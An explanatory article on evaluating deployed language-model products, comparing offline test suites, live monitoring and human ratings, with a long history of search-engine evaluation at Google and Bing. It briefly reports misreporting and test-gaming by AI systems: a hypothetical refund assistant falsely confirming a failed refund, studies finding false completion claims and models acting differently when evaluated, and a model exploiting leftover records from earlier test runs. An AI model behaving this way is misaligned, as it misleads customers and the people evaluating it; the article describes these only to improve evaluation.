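# Combining Offline Evals, Live Monitoring and Human Ratings for Deployed AI Systems

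## Three sources of evidence about a deployed AI system

Teams that run products built on large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, have three sources of evidence about how well those products work in use: tests they run before a release, measurements they take on live traffic, and ratings by people who read the output. Search engine teams combined the same three long before large language models existed. The practice is newer for language models. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST. Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, concluded that methods and common terms for measuring AI systems after release are still at an early stage.

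### Why a language-model product is hard to test

A test of ordinary software gives the program a known input and checks that the output equals the expected one. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, explains that this breaks down for language models because the output varies between runs, the same meaning can be worded in many ways, users' expectations are rarely written down, and the supplier may change the model without announcing a new version.

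The variation persists even when engineers try to switch it off by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of the next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The answers differed because a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. Software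 that fixed the order made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds to process a load that the standard version finished in 26.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an airline's agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools, that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five. The paper scores each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, an even split scores 0, and three successes in five score 0.04. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it, and consistency was low for all of them, including the newest. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026)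 found similar variation over five identical runs of 108 professional tasks. Depending on the model, between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. One run of a test is therefore only a sample, and a team that treats it as conclusive will sometimes ship or reject a version by luck.

No list of test cases can cover everything customers write. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners, including builders of company chatbots that receive hundreds of thousands of unpredictable questions. Even a familiar request can fail when it is worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning and found that some models did noticeably worse.

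A grader that checks for one expected answer will also reject good ones. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a simulated flight booking in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The customer got a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the test recorded a failure. In another test, the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

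Finally, a system's prompt and users can change after it is tested. Commey added general-purpose rules to a prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each request, and reran 30 questions that required cited answers from supplied documents. One model's score fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. The models were small and 30 questions are few, so the size of that fall is weak evidence about other products, but many teams would make this kind of edit without testing it. Users' questions also change. For example, a shop that starts selling furniture will get questions about delivery to the fourth floor. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

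### One refund conversation

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a week and can issue refunds. Nobody at the shop reviews the assistant's actions before they affect a customer's money, whereas a programmer can read a coding assistant's suggestion before accepting it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore hold customer-service systems to a stricter standard of reliability. In their simulated customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model.

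A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The assistant verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order, retrieves the returns policy and calls the refund tool. The payment system times out and no refund is issued, but the assistant sends a friendly message confirming that the money is on its way. The customer thanks it, and the conversation ends.

The **trace** is the full record of this interaction: the messages on both sides, each tool call with its result, and the intermediate steps. It includes the time-out, which the customer never saw. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. Here, the outcome is whether the shop's database contains a refund. The distinction matters because Sediqin and colleagues confirmed false claims of completion in the output of every model they tested.

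A **grader** is whatever assigns the score, and it can be code, a language model or a person. Code can check the payments database quickly and at almost no cost, but it cannot judge tone. A language model used as a grader, called an **LLM judge**, can assess whether the reply was courteous and followed the returns policy. A person following written instructions can assess all of this, and their score is a **human rating**. Anthropic's sample test for a refund conversation uses several graders. Code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was $100 or less and that the system shows a processed refund, while an LLM judge checks for empathy, a clear explanation and an answer grounded in the policy. The kettle conversation might do well on all of the judge's criteria but would fail the database check.

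Two days later the customer returns and asks where the money is. That question is a **user signal**, which is evidence from users themselves of whether they are satisfied. Users can give it directly, as with a thumbs-down, or the team can infer it, as from a repeated question. The customer's thanks at the end of the first conversation was also a user signal, but a misleading one. People produce both user signals and human ratings, so the two are easy to confuse, but a customer follows no instructions, sees only one side of the exchange and never opens the trace. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, 17 of the 19 practitioners collected user feedback, and several doubted the worth of a bare thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One who worked on legal research pointed out that an answer can go wrong in many specific ways and a thumbs-down does not identify which. Users can also correct the developers.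 Another practitioner, who worked on voice systems for cars, recalled sessions in which the engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result.

### Where the cases come from and who grades them

An **offline eval** is a test on a fixed set of cases, with no effect on real users. An **online eval** is any measurement of quality on live traffic. It can take the form of **monitoring**, the continuous scoring of live traces and user signals with no comparison group, or of an **A/B test**, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions and compares what happens to them. (Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any kind of measurement after release, which would take in experiments as well.)

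These terms all describe where the cases come from and leave open who or what grades them. People often confuse the two, treating offline evals as automatic and human judgement as a separate stage. An A/B test, for example, splits live traffic between versions, and code may do all the scoring by counting repeat contacts or completed refunds. Yet even Anthropic, whose definitions are otherwise careful, lists A/B testing among the methods of human graders.

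The kettle conversation can be graded live or offline. As a live trace, it can go to the database check, an LLM judge or a person. An engineer can then copy it into the fixed set, with a dummy payment system that times out on purpose, and the same three graders can score each new version of the assistant on it. LangChain's *Evaluation concepts*, part of the manual for a commercial evaluation tool, points out that a fixed case can include a reference answer written in advance, while a live trace has none. A grader that compares the reply with a reference answer therefore works only offline, but checks on tone, format or forbidden content work in both settings. On the shop's live traffic, code can establish that a promised refund is missing, but someone has to decide case by case whether the customer was entitled to it. The tools also separate the choice of grader from the choice between live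 and offline evaluation. Langfuse's *Core Concepts*, from another toolmaker, describes a single format for scores from people, LLM judges, code and users, which a team can attach to a live trace or an offline run.

Companies collect human ratings both before release and on live cases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models built more for entertainment than for practical help. Before each release, when there is no live data on the new model, people compare its replies side by side with the old model's. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) reports that 40 human support agents annotated more than 5,000 real customer cases during their normal work, about 11 a day each, and stayed about as productive as colleagues who annotated nothing. In the company's earlier process, annotators worked through stored logs and simulated conversations, and each model update took three months.

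### What each source can observe

Whether customers encounter a failure before the team does depends on where the cases come from, but the cost of evaluation depends mostly on the grader. Commey gives rough figures from the literature for grading 1,000 outputs: $1,000 or more and several days for people, $10 to $50 and some hours for an LLM judge, and about a cent and a few seconds for an exact-match check in code. Langfuse's *LLM Evaluation* gives a somewhat wider range for the judge, one to ten cents per assessment. At that rate, the shop would pay $1,000 to $10,000 a week to have a judge assess all 100,000 conversations once, or $50 to $500 for a 5% sample. By Commey's figures, having people grade them all would cost at least $100,000.

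The table combines these figures with Anthropic's comparison of methods. Measurement on live traffic has three rows because monitoring, A/B tests and user signals differ a good deal in speed and in what they can detect.

| Source | What it can observe | How fast it answers | What it costs | Do users meet the failure first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline eval | Behaviour on cases that someone thought to include, often with a known right answer | Seconds to hours with automated graders | Work to build and maintain the set; little per run | No |
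| Monitoring | Real requests, including ones nobody foresaw, without a reference answer | Seconds to hours with automated graders | Almost nothing for code; cents per LLM judgement | Yes |
| A/B test | The difference a change makes to what users do | Days or weeks | Enough traffic, and some users on what may be the worse version | Yes |
| User signals | Satisfaction or annoyance, seldom the cause | At once, or days later when a customer returns | Free, but sparse and noisy | Yes |
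| Human ratings | Subtle faults and matters of judgement | Days | A dollar or more per case | Only if the cases are live |

An offline eval would catch the kettle failure only if someone had thought to simulate a payment time-out. If the shop had set up the database check, monitoring could catch it within minutes, but one customer would already have received a false promise. An A/B test would probably miss it unless such failures were more frequent in the new version than in the old one. A human rater who opened the trace would very likely spot it, but at a few hundred ratings a week, the chance of that conversation being selected is well under one in a hundred.

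Such comparisons rest more on experience than on measurement. Anthropic sells models, and LangChain and Langfuse sell the tools their manuals describe, so they are not independent sources. There is little independent evidence, especially about monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry literature, found only nine sources that had evaluated their approach in live production, and little evaluation of any kind for generative AI.

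### The loop

Teams connect the sources in a loop. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers, does this for support agents that handle matters such as card delivery and debt. LLM judges score each new candidate offline on real or simulated conversations. Only candidates that match or beat the current version go on to an A/B test with customers, and the live results guide the next round of changes. The shop would work in much the same way. It runs a new version of the assistant on the fixed set, releases it to some of its customers, and measures what happens. People rate a sample of conversations from before and after the release, both to find faults and for **calibration**, which means measuring how far the automated graders differ from human ratings and correcting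 for it. The shop adds failures from live traffic to the fixed set. Once it has fixed the fault in the cracked kettle case, that case, including the time-out, becomes a **regression test**, which is a case the assistant now handles and the shop reruns before each release to check that a change hasn't broken it again.

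## How search engines combined raters, test collections and live experiments

Decades before the support assistant, search engineers faced the same problem: people type an endless variety of requests, and the best response is often a matter of opinion. Researchers built a reusable offline test for search in the 1960s. Web search companies later added thousands of human raters and continual live experiments, partly because they found that clicks, queries and revenue can all go up when results get worse.

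### Test collections

A test collection is a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to which queries. Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, established the method. His best-known collection contained 1,400 research papers, mostly on aerodynamics, and more than 200 questions. To get the questions, he asked researchers who had recently published papers to write down the problem that had prompted their research. Students searched the collection for papers that might bear on each question, and the researchers graded the papers the students found.

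Once the judgements were recorded, Cleverdon could test any indexing scheme on the same questions and count how many relevant and irrelevant papers it returned. Simple schemes based on single words from the papers did at least as well as the elaborate controlled vocabularies that many librarians favoured.

The method assumes that a document's relevance to a query is the same for every searcher and doesn't depend on what else the searcher has read. This is untrue, since someone who has just read one article gets little from a second that repeats it. But the assumption lets people grade each pair of query and document once, and engineers can then reuse the grades to test any number of systems with almost no extra work.

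In 1992 NIST began annual evaluations called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), with collections of hundreds of thousands of documents. Judging every document for every query was no longer possible, because 50 queries and 700,000 documents would have required 35 million judgements. NIST instead used a method called pooling. Each participating team submitted its ranked results, assessors judged only the documents near the top of at least one team's list (typically the top 100), and the scoring counted everything else as irrelevant. Pooling can therefore penalise a later system for finding a good document that all the earlier ones missed. The flight-booking test that failed an agent for finding a better deal than its designers expected had the same weakness.

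Assessors also disagree with each other. Ellen Voorhees of NIST had additional assessors rejudge documents for 49 TREC queries. The sets of documents that two assessors called relevant overlapped by less than half, but the order in which the competing systems finished hardly changed. A strict assessor lowers every system's score by a similar amount. Test collections are thus much better at showing which of two systems is better than at showing how good either of them is. (Some search teams now have language models make the judgements.)

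### Scoring a ranked list

Cleverdon's counts take no account of order, but people read search results from the top and often stop early. The most common measure that allows for this is **normalised discounted cumulative gain**, or nDCG. Raters grade each result, for example from 0 for useless to 3 for ideal. The formula divides each grade by a number that grows with the result's position, and adds up the results:

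DCG = Σ gradeᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1)

Here i is the result's position in the list. The first result counts in full, the third for half, and the seventh for a third. nDCG is the total divided by the total for the best possible order of the same results, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that the online shop's help centre has a search box, and a customer types "refund broken kettle". The search returns four pages:

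| Position | Help page | Grade | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General returns policy | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Removing limescale from a kettle | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Refunds for items that arrive damaged | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | How long refunds take | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |

The contributions add up to 3.93. The best order, with grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0, would total 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. The nDCG is therefore 3.93 ÷ 4.76, or 0.83. Swapping the first and third pages would raise it to 0.93, while swapping the second and fourth would raise it only to 0.87. Engineers average the scores over all queries in the collection.

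The score depends on choices that aren't based on any measurement, such as how much more an ideal page counts than a marginal one. Many teams replace each grade with 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, so that an ideal page counts seven times as much as a marginal one instead of three times. The same list then scores 0.74. Normalising also hides some failures. If the help centre has nothing better than one marginal page on a subject, a search that puts that page first scores a perfect 1, even though the customer still has no answer.

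### Which queries to judge

A test collection is fixed, while the queries sent to a web search engine keep changing. In *Search evaluation at Google*, Huffman (2008), who led that work at the time, wrote that the company received many millions of queries every day that it had never seen before and would never see again. The team could judge only a sample of queries, so the evaluation depended heavily on how it chose that sample.

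Huffman imagined an engineer who proposes moving every page whose title starts with the letter T up three places, and who supports the idea with several hand-picked queries whose results it improves. Huffman was confident that the rule would do much worse than the existing ranking on a representative sample of the queries it affects. Almost any change to a ranking helps some searches and harms others, so a few good examples are very weak evidence. A developer who shows colleagues five conversations that a new prompt improved has the same problem.

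Even a random sample can mislead if every query counts equally. Google once tested an update that made its search engine treat more words as synonyms. The update looked quite positive on an unweighted sample of affected queries. The team then used a sample weighted by how much each change in the results was likely to matter to users, so a query with three new results at the top counted for much more than one where the ninth and tenth results swapped places. On this sample, the team saw that the update went much too far. In Chinese, for example, it treated "small" and "big" as synonyms.

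Weighting can reverse a verdict. Suppose a change affects 100 queries. For 80 of them it slightly improves the order at the bottom of the page, and for the other 20 it puts worse results at the top. If all queries count equally, the change has 80 wins and 20 losses. If a change at the top counts ten times as much as one at the bottom, the score is 80 points in favour and 200 against. With a weight of three instead of ten, the change would win by 80 to 60. Huffman does not give Google's weights. Because the choice of weights can decide the outcome, it is safer for a team to set them before it sees the results.

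The online shop has even more reason to weight its cases, because a new version of the assistant might sound slightly friendlier in 900 conversations but refund the wrong amount in ten. If every conversation counted equally, that version would look like an obvious improvement.

### What Google's raters do

Google uses more than 10,000 raters around the world, who must study its guidelines and pass a test on them before they start. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes a typical task. Google gives a group of raters a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries, with two pages of results for each query, one from the current search engine and one from the version under consideration. The raters assess whether each result on both pages meets the need behind the query and whether its source is trustworthy.

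Rating a result can take some research. For the query "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider how easy the instructions are to follow and whether the pictures help, then look up whether the author has cooking credentials or has published other well-reviewed recipes. Raters did not type the query themselves, so they have to judge what a person in their country would probably have wanted.

Google's guidelines make the judgements of thousands of raters comparable. They are public, run to more than 170 pages and end with a log of changes. In 2017 the company added more detailed examples of low-quality pages, including hoaxes and misleading information. Google also revises instructions that raters apply inconsistently, because inconsistency makes the ratings less reliable. In 2020 it added advice on when a dictionary or encyclopedia entry is a useful result, which raters had found hard to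 decide.

In Google's "side-by-side experiments", raters also state which of two sets of results they prefer and why. This reveals differences that grading each page separately can miss. For example, five excellent pages with the same information would each get a high grade, but a rater may prefer a more varied set.

### Live experiments and launch review

Raters can judge the quality of a result, but they can't show how people will respond to it in their own searches, so Google often combines ratings with live experiments. Huffman describes a possible plan for testing more suggestions in the "related searches" feature across several countries and languages. Google would show the new suggestions to users and measure how often they clicked, by locale and by the position of each suggestion. Evaluators in each locale would also grade individual suggestions for appropriateness, usefulness and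 relevance. Raters would catch a suggestion that attracts many clicks because it is lurid, while low click rates would help identify sensible suggestions that interest no one.

Google's live search experiments usually start with 0.1% of people, according to *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. The company compares them with a control group on many measures, including what they click, how long they take to click, how many queries they make and how often they abandon one. Experienced engineers and data scientists, with input from legal and privacy experts, then review the rater and live traffic results together and decide whether to launch. The person who proposed the change has to show that it makes things better, so a neutral result is not enough.

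Google has published counts of this work for several years:

| Year | Rater quality tests | Side-by-side experiments | Live experiments | Launches | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | – | – | over 450 | Huffman |
| 2016 | 130,336 | 18,015 | 9,800 | 1,653 | Schwartz |
| 2019 | 383,605 | 62,937 | over 17,000 | over 3,600 | Sullivan |
| 2023 | 719,326 | 124,942 | 16,871 | 4,781 | Google |

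The 2016 figures come from Schwartz, in *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, a trade press report on Google's own website. Between 2016 and 2023, launches almost tripled and rater tests grew more than fivefold, so the number of rater tests per launch rose from about 79 to about 150. Live experiments grew much less and were slightly fewer in 2023 than in 2019. Google therefore used its raters more as live testing became routine.

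The table doesn't show what share of ideas failed, because one launch may need several experiments. Sullivan nevertheless argues that the gap between 17,000 live experiments and 3,600 launches shows that only the best ideas get through. Microsoft's figure is easier to interpret. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, even though the professionals who proposed them expected them to work. It also cites an estimate that about 10% of Google's roughly 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009 led to a change in the business.

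### Ratings and rankings

Sullivan says Google uses ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems are working. Google stresses that raters do not set rankings, so a low rating for a recipe site does not move that site down the page. Sullivan points out that raters could never cover hundreds of billions of changing pages.

Evidence from the antitrust case *United States v. Google* complicates this account. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled in 2024 that Google unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising, and issued its remedies opinion on September 2, 2025. The litigation brought public attention to Google's internal information satisfaction (IS) score. Google derives this score from raters' judgements and uses it to track the quality of its results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality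 Continues To Improve* explained the term, which had appeared in one of Google's filings.

The 2025 opinion also describes a ranking model, RankEmbed BERT. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the model is trained on 70 days of search logs and on scores from human quality raters. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* also lists human quality assessments among the training data. Raters' scores therefore influence rankings indirectly. The model learns from many ratings what raters tend to approve of and applies this to pages that no rater has seen, but no single rating determines the position of the page that was rated.

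Both descriptions can be true, but using ratings in this way can make the evaluation misleading. If a team trains a system on its raters' judgements and then has the same raters evaluate it under the same guidelines, the score can rise because the system has learned the raters' habits. Suppose raters overvalue long pages that display many credentials. The trained system will favour such pages, the raters will approve, and the team will see an improvement that users don't experience. Keeping some rated queries out of the training data does not solve this, since the raters have the same habits on those queries too. A live experiment can reveal the problem because its evidence comes from users instead of the raters. A team that trains a support assistant on human ratings needs a similar outside check for the same reason.

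### Why clicks mislead

Live experiments on search rely heavily on clicks, which are plentiful and free but hard to interpret. People click the top result more than the second partly because it is at the top, a tendency known as position bias. They still tend to do so when an experimenter swaps the two results without telling them. Because the order itself produces many of the clicks, an engineer who treats clicks as votes for quality will conclude that the current order is right, even when it isn't.

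People also click before they see the page, so a click reflects the appeal of the title and summary. A misleading title can get more clicks than an accurate one. A good result may need no click. Someone who searches for a city's time zone and sees it in the summary will leave satisfied, but the logs will look the same as if they had found nothing and given up. Google counts abandoned queries among its measures, but the count can't separate these two cases.

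Recorded clicks sometimes rise only because of how a site counts them. Kohavi and colleagues describe a change that ran a small piece of extra code whenever a user clicked a search result. It made the site slightly slower, which normally puts people off, but recorded clicks went up. The browser reports a click by sending a small message to the server as the user leaves the page, and the message can get lost if the next page opens too quickly. The extra delay gave more messages time to arrive, so the site recorded more clicks even though users were clicking no more than before.

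### Interleaving

The two groups in an A/B test consist of different people. Some click a great deal and others hardly at all, and these differences can easily hide a small difference between the rankings. Interleaving avoids this by merging both rankings into one list and letting each user choose between them without knowing it. The most common version, team-draft interleaving, works in the way that two captains pick sides for a game:

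1. The software tosses a coin to decide which ranking picks first in the round.
2. That ranking adds its highest result that is not yet on the merged list, and the other ranking then does the same. The software records which of them supplied each result.
3. Further rounds follow, each with a new coin toss, until the list is full.
4. The user sees an ordinary page of results, with no sign of where each came from.
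5. Each click counts for the ranking that supplied the result. The ranking with more clicks wins the query, and equal numbers make a tie.
6. After many queries, the team tests whether one ranking has won more often than chance would explain.

Suppose ranking A lists pages P, Q, R and S, and ranking B lists Q, T, P and U. A wins the first toss and adds P, and then B adds Q. B wins the second toss and adds T. A's next page, Q, is already on the list, so A adds R. The user sees P, Q, T and R, and clicks Q and T. B wins the query by two clicks to none. The click on Q counts for B, even though A also listed Q, because B ranked it higher and so added it first.

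The coin tosses deal with position bias by making each ranking equally likely to go first in every round. Over many queries, both rankings get the same share of the favourable positions, so a user who clicked only on the top result, whatever it was, would favour neither.

Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, tested interleaving with data from two major commercial search engines and a search system for scientific papers. Interleaving generally agreed with human relevance judgements about which of two rankings was better. It also needed far fewer queries to give a reliable result than measures such as clicks per query or the rate of abandoned searches, which compare separate groups of users. In the scientific search system, researchers had deliberately made the ranking worse, for example by shuffling results, so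 they knew which version was better. Interleaving identified the better version, but the ordinary click measures did not do so reliably. Chapelle and colleagues also made interleaving more sensitive by learning from data how much weight to give each kind of click, instead of counting all clicks equally.

The agreement between interleaving and human judgements is good evidence for both methods, because they have little in common. Raters work slowly from written instructions on other people's queries, while users click quickly on results for their own queries. nDCG correlates more strongly with interleaving than the other traditional offline measures do.

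In later work on shopping searches, *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports 60 times the sensitivity of A/B tests in ten live experiments. Its method merges the lists differently and corrects for the bias this introduces. The results also correlated highly with those of the corresponding A/B tests. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, which reports as many as 75 such experiments, argues that such quick live tests let engineers rely less on going back and forth between offline and online evaluation. This is reasonable when a bad ranking would, at worst, waste a shopper's time.

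However, interleaving can't show whether people would search more often, buy more or come back next month if they had the new ranking all the time, because each user sees a mixture of the two rankings. Search companies still need A/B tests for that, and they have to decide what to measure in them.

### The Bing ranking bug

A bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed how badly that decision can go wrong. During an experiment, the bug caused Bing to show some users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user, which leave out immediate repeats of the same query, went up by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Microsoft's executives had two main long-term goals for Bing, its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, and the measures closest to those goals made the bug look like a large improvement.

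When the main results were bad, people had to search again, which raised the number of queries. The advertisements also became more useful by comparison, so people clicked on them more, which raised revenue. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money at first, but then starts losing customers.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

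distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judged its experiments. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. People who are satisfied with a search engine come back to it more often, so sessions per user should go up when quality improves. Distinct queries per session should usually go down, because people finish sooner, but they can also go down because people give up. The number of users isn't informative in an experiment, because the experimenters fix the size of each group.

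Suppose a typical user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22, which looks like a 10% improvement. If the user then gets tired of Bing and has only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short experiment would record only the increase because it would end before the user cut back.

Queries per user was a **proxy metric**, a quick measurement used in place of a more important outcome that is slow or costly to measure. Sessions per user is also a proxy, but a better one, because making the results worse is unlikely to increase it. Habits change slowly, however, so an experiment may have to run for a long time before it affects them, and Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures, running an experiment longer did not make the estimate more precise. They also assume,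 without showing it, that a better experience will eventually bring in more users. They do not report what happened to sessions per user while the bug was live, so the case is stronger evidence against the old measures than for the new one.

Revenue can still be informative if something else guards against this kind of error. Kohavi's later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which has the same title as the paper, describes a test of a new layout for Bing's ad titles. A few hours into the test, an automatic alert warned that revenue was suspiciously high. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, such as charging advertisers twice, but this increase was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Revenue alone could not have distinguished the successful layout from the disastrous bug, but the key measures of user experience had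 not significantly worsened, and the result held when Microsoft repeated the experiment over a long period.

The 2024 ruling in the Google case also shows a weak link between revenue and quality. It cites a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. The court treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since users had few alternatives. Evaluators may therefore never see a decline in quality reflected in revenue if customers can't easily leave.

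### What carries over to AI assistants

Google has used many of these methods to evaluate generated answers. Before it launched AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, Google tested them with its rating programme and side-by-side comparisons. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (November 2025) reported that the company was showing some users two answers from AI Mode, its conversational search, and asking which they preferred. Representative samples, impact weights and detailed rater guidelines are equally suitable for evaluating assistants.

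The test collection transfers less well to assistants. A search engine selects from documents that already exist, so a grade for the page on damaged items remains valid however a new ranking reorders the list. An assistant writes a new reply each time, so the shop can reuse its questions, but a person or an automated grader has to grade the new replies for every version. This is a large part of why teams that build assistants depend so much on automated graders.

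Grading item by item is also unreliable for conversations. The score for a ranked list is a sum over results that raters can judge one at a time, but a conversation can fail even when each message seems good. In the cracked kettle case, most of the steps went well, so averaging their grades would give a high score to a conversation that left the customer without a refund. Each customer message also depends on the assistant's earlier replies, so the shop can't interleave two assistants message by message and credit each with its share of the result.

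Actions are even harder to compare than written answers. A user can read two answers and pick one, but the shop can issue a refund only once, and a customer offered a choice of two refunds would take the larger. The shop can compare actions offline with a dummy payment system, or live in an A/B test, which requires more traffic than interleaving.

Even Bing's better measure, sessions per user, would mislead the shop if it were used to judge the support assistant. People return to a good search engine because they have new questions, but a customer often returns to a support assistant because the last conversation didn't solve the problem. The customer who came back two days later to ask about the missing kettle refund would raise the assistant's score.

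## Offline test suites

An offline test suite is to a support assistant what a test collection is to a search engine. Each test case sets up a situation, such as a customer with a request and an order in a copy of the shop's database, and states what must be true at the end for the assistant to pass.

### Building the cases

Anthropic recommends starting a suite with 20 to 50 simple cases based on real failures. That is enough at first because early changes to a product tend to have large effects, but teams often put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds of cases. They can find cases in the bug tracker, the support queue and the list of things developers already check by hand. The shop could start with the cracked kettle and the payment time-out. Commey suggests adding pairs of requests that look alike but need different answers, such as returning a damaged item and returning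 one the customer no longer wants.

Each case needs a clear criterion for success. Anthropic's rule is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. "The assistant handles the refund well" would not meet it. For the kettle case, the shop could require the assistant to pass the conversation to a person and not to say the refund has gone through.

The simulated customer's instructions can be ambiguous too. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They wrote the customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database was correct. If the instructions didn't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, and the agent would sometimes fail even when it acted correctly. To find such gaps, they ran each retail task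 more than 40 times and checked every task with a low success rate.

Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution for each case, a worked answer that passes all the graders. This shows that the case is solvable and that the graders work. If a strong model fails a case in all 100 attempts, the case is probably broken.

Some cases should test that the assistant doesn't act when it shouldn't. If the correct outcome of every refund case is a refund, a version that refunds everybody will get a perfect score. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it needed both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. The shop could include a customer whose return period has expired and another who only wants to know how refunds work.

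But an assistant can pass such cases for the wrong reason. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that never replied would pass. (*SEATauBench* (2026) reports that the retail and airline tasks have since had several corrections.) The shop should therefore also check that the assistant told the customer why it refused.

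Every run should start from a fresh copy of the test database. Otherwise, a refund left over from one run could make the next run pass or fail regardless of what the assistant does. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of changes left by earlier attempts.

Finally, as the kettle conversation showed, the graders should check the outcome as well as the trace. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the designers didn't think of. But checking only the outcome can miss some rule violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass one of their tasks even if it processed a return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires. The shop would need to check the trace for steps that matter whatever the outcome, such as verifying the customer's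 identity.

### Capability tests and regression tests

A capability test measures something the assistant can't yet do reliably. Anthropic recommends that these tests start with a low pass rate, so there is room to improve. Regression tests cover what the assistant already does well, and their pass rate should stay close to 100%.

Suppose the shop wants the assistant to handle refunds on orders paid for with two cards. It writes 30 cases, and the current version passes six. Over the next two months, the developers improve the assistant until it passes all 30. The shop then adds the cases to its regression suite, which it runs before every release. A score of 27 would have been progress during development, but now it means something has probably broken.

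The shop should report the two pass rates separately. Suppose it has 170 regression cases, all passing, and 30 capability cases, of which six pass. The combined score is 176 out of 200. If a new version passes ten more capability cases but breaks eight regression cases, the combined score rises to 178, even though eight kinds of request that used to work now fail.

One successful run is not enough reason to move a case into the regression suite, because a case that the assistant handles correctly only 75% of the time will usually pass a single run. If the shop requires ten passes in a row, that case will qualify only about 6% of the time.

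### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe performance over repeated attempts. **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If the support assistant has a 75% chance of success on each attempt at a refund case, the results are:

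| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23.7% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.6% |

pass@k suits products in which someone can discard the bad attempts, such as a tool that drafts several versions of a program and runs tests to find one that works. The shop's customers each get one attempt, and the shop can't issue three refunds and keep the best. If three customers arrive with the same problem, pass^3 gives the chance that all of them get the right result, which is only 42%.

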